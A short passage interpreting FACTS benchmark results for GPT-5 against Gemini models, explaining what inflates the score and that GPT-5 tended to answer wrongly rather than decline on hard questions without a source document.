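The FACTS figure covers the widest range of requests, but evasive answers and the judges' false alarms both inflate it. It is more useful for comparing models on the same leaderboard, where GPT-5 was 4.6 points behind Gemini 2.5 Pro, more than the margin of error, and level with Gemini 2.5 Flash and Gemini 3 Pro.

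The 81% is a reason for caution when using GPT-5 without a document, because when the model did not know the answer to a difficult question, it usually gave a wrong answer instead of declining. The figure is not evidence of how GPT-5 handles a document it is given.
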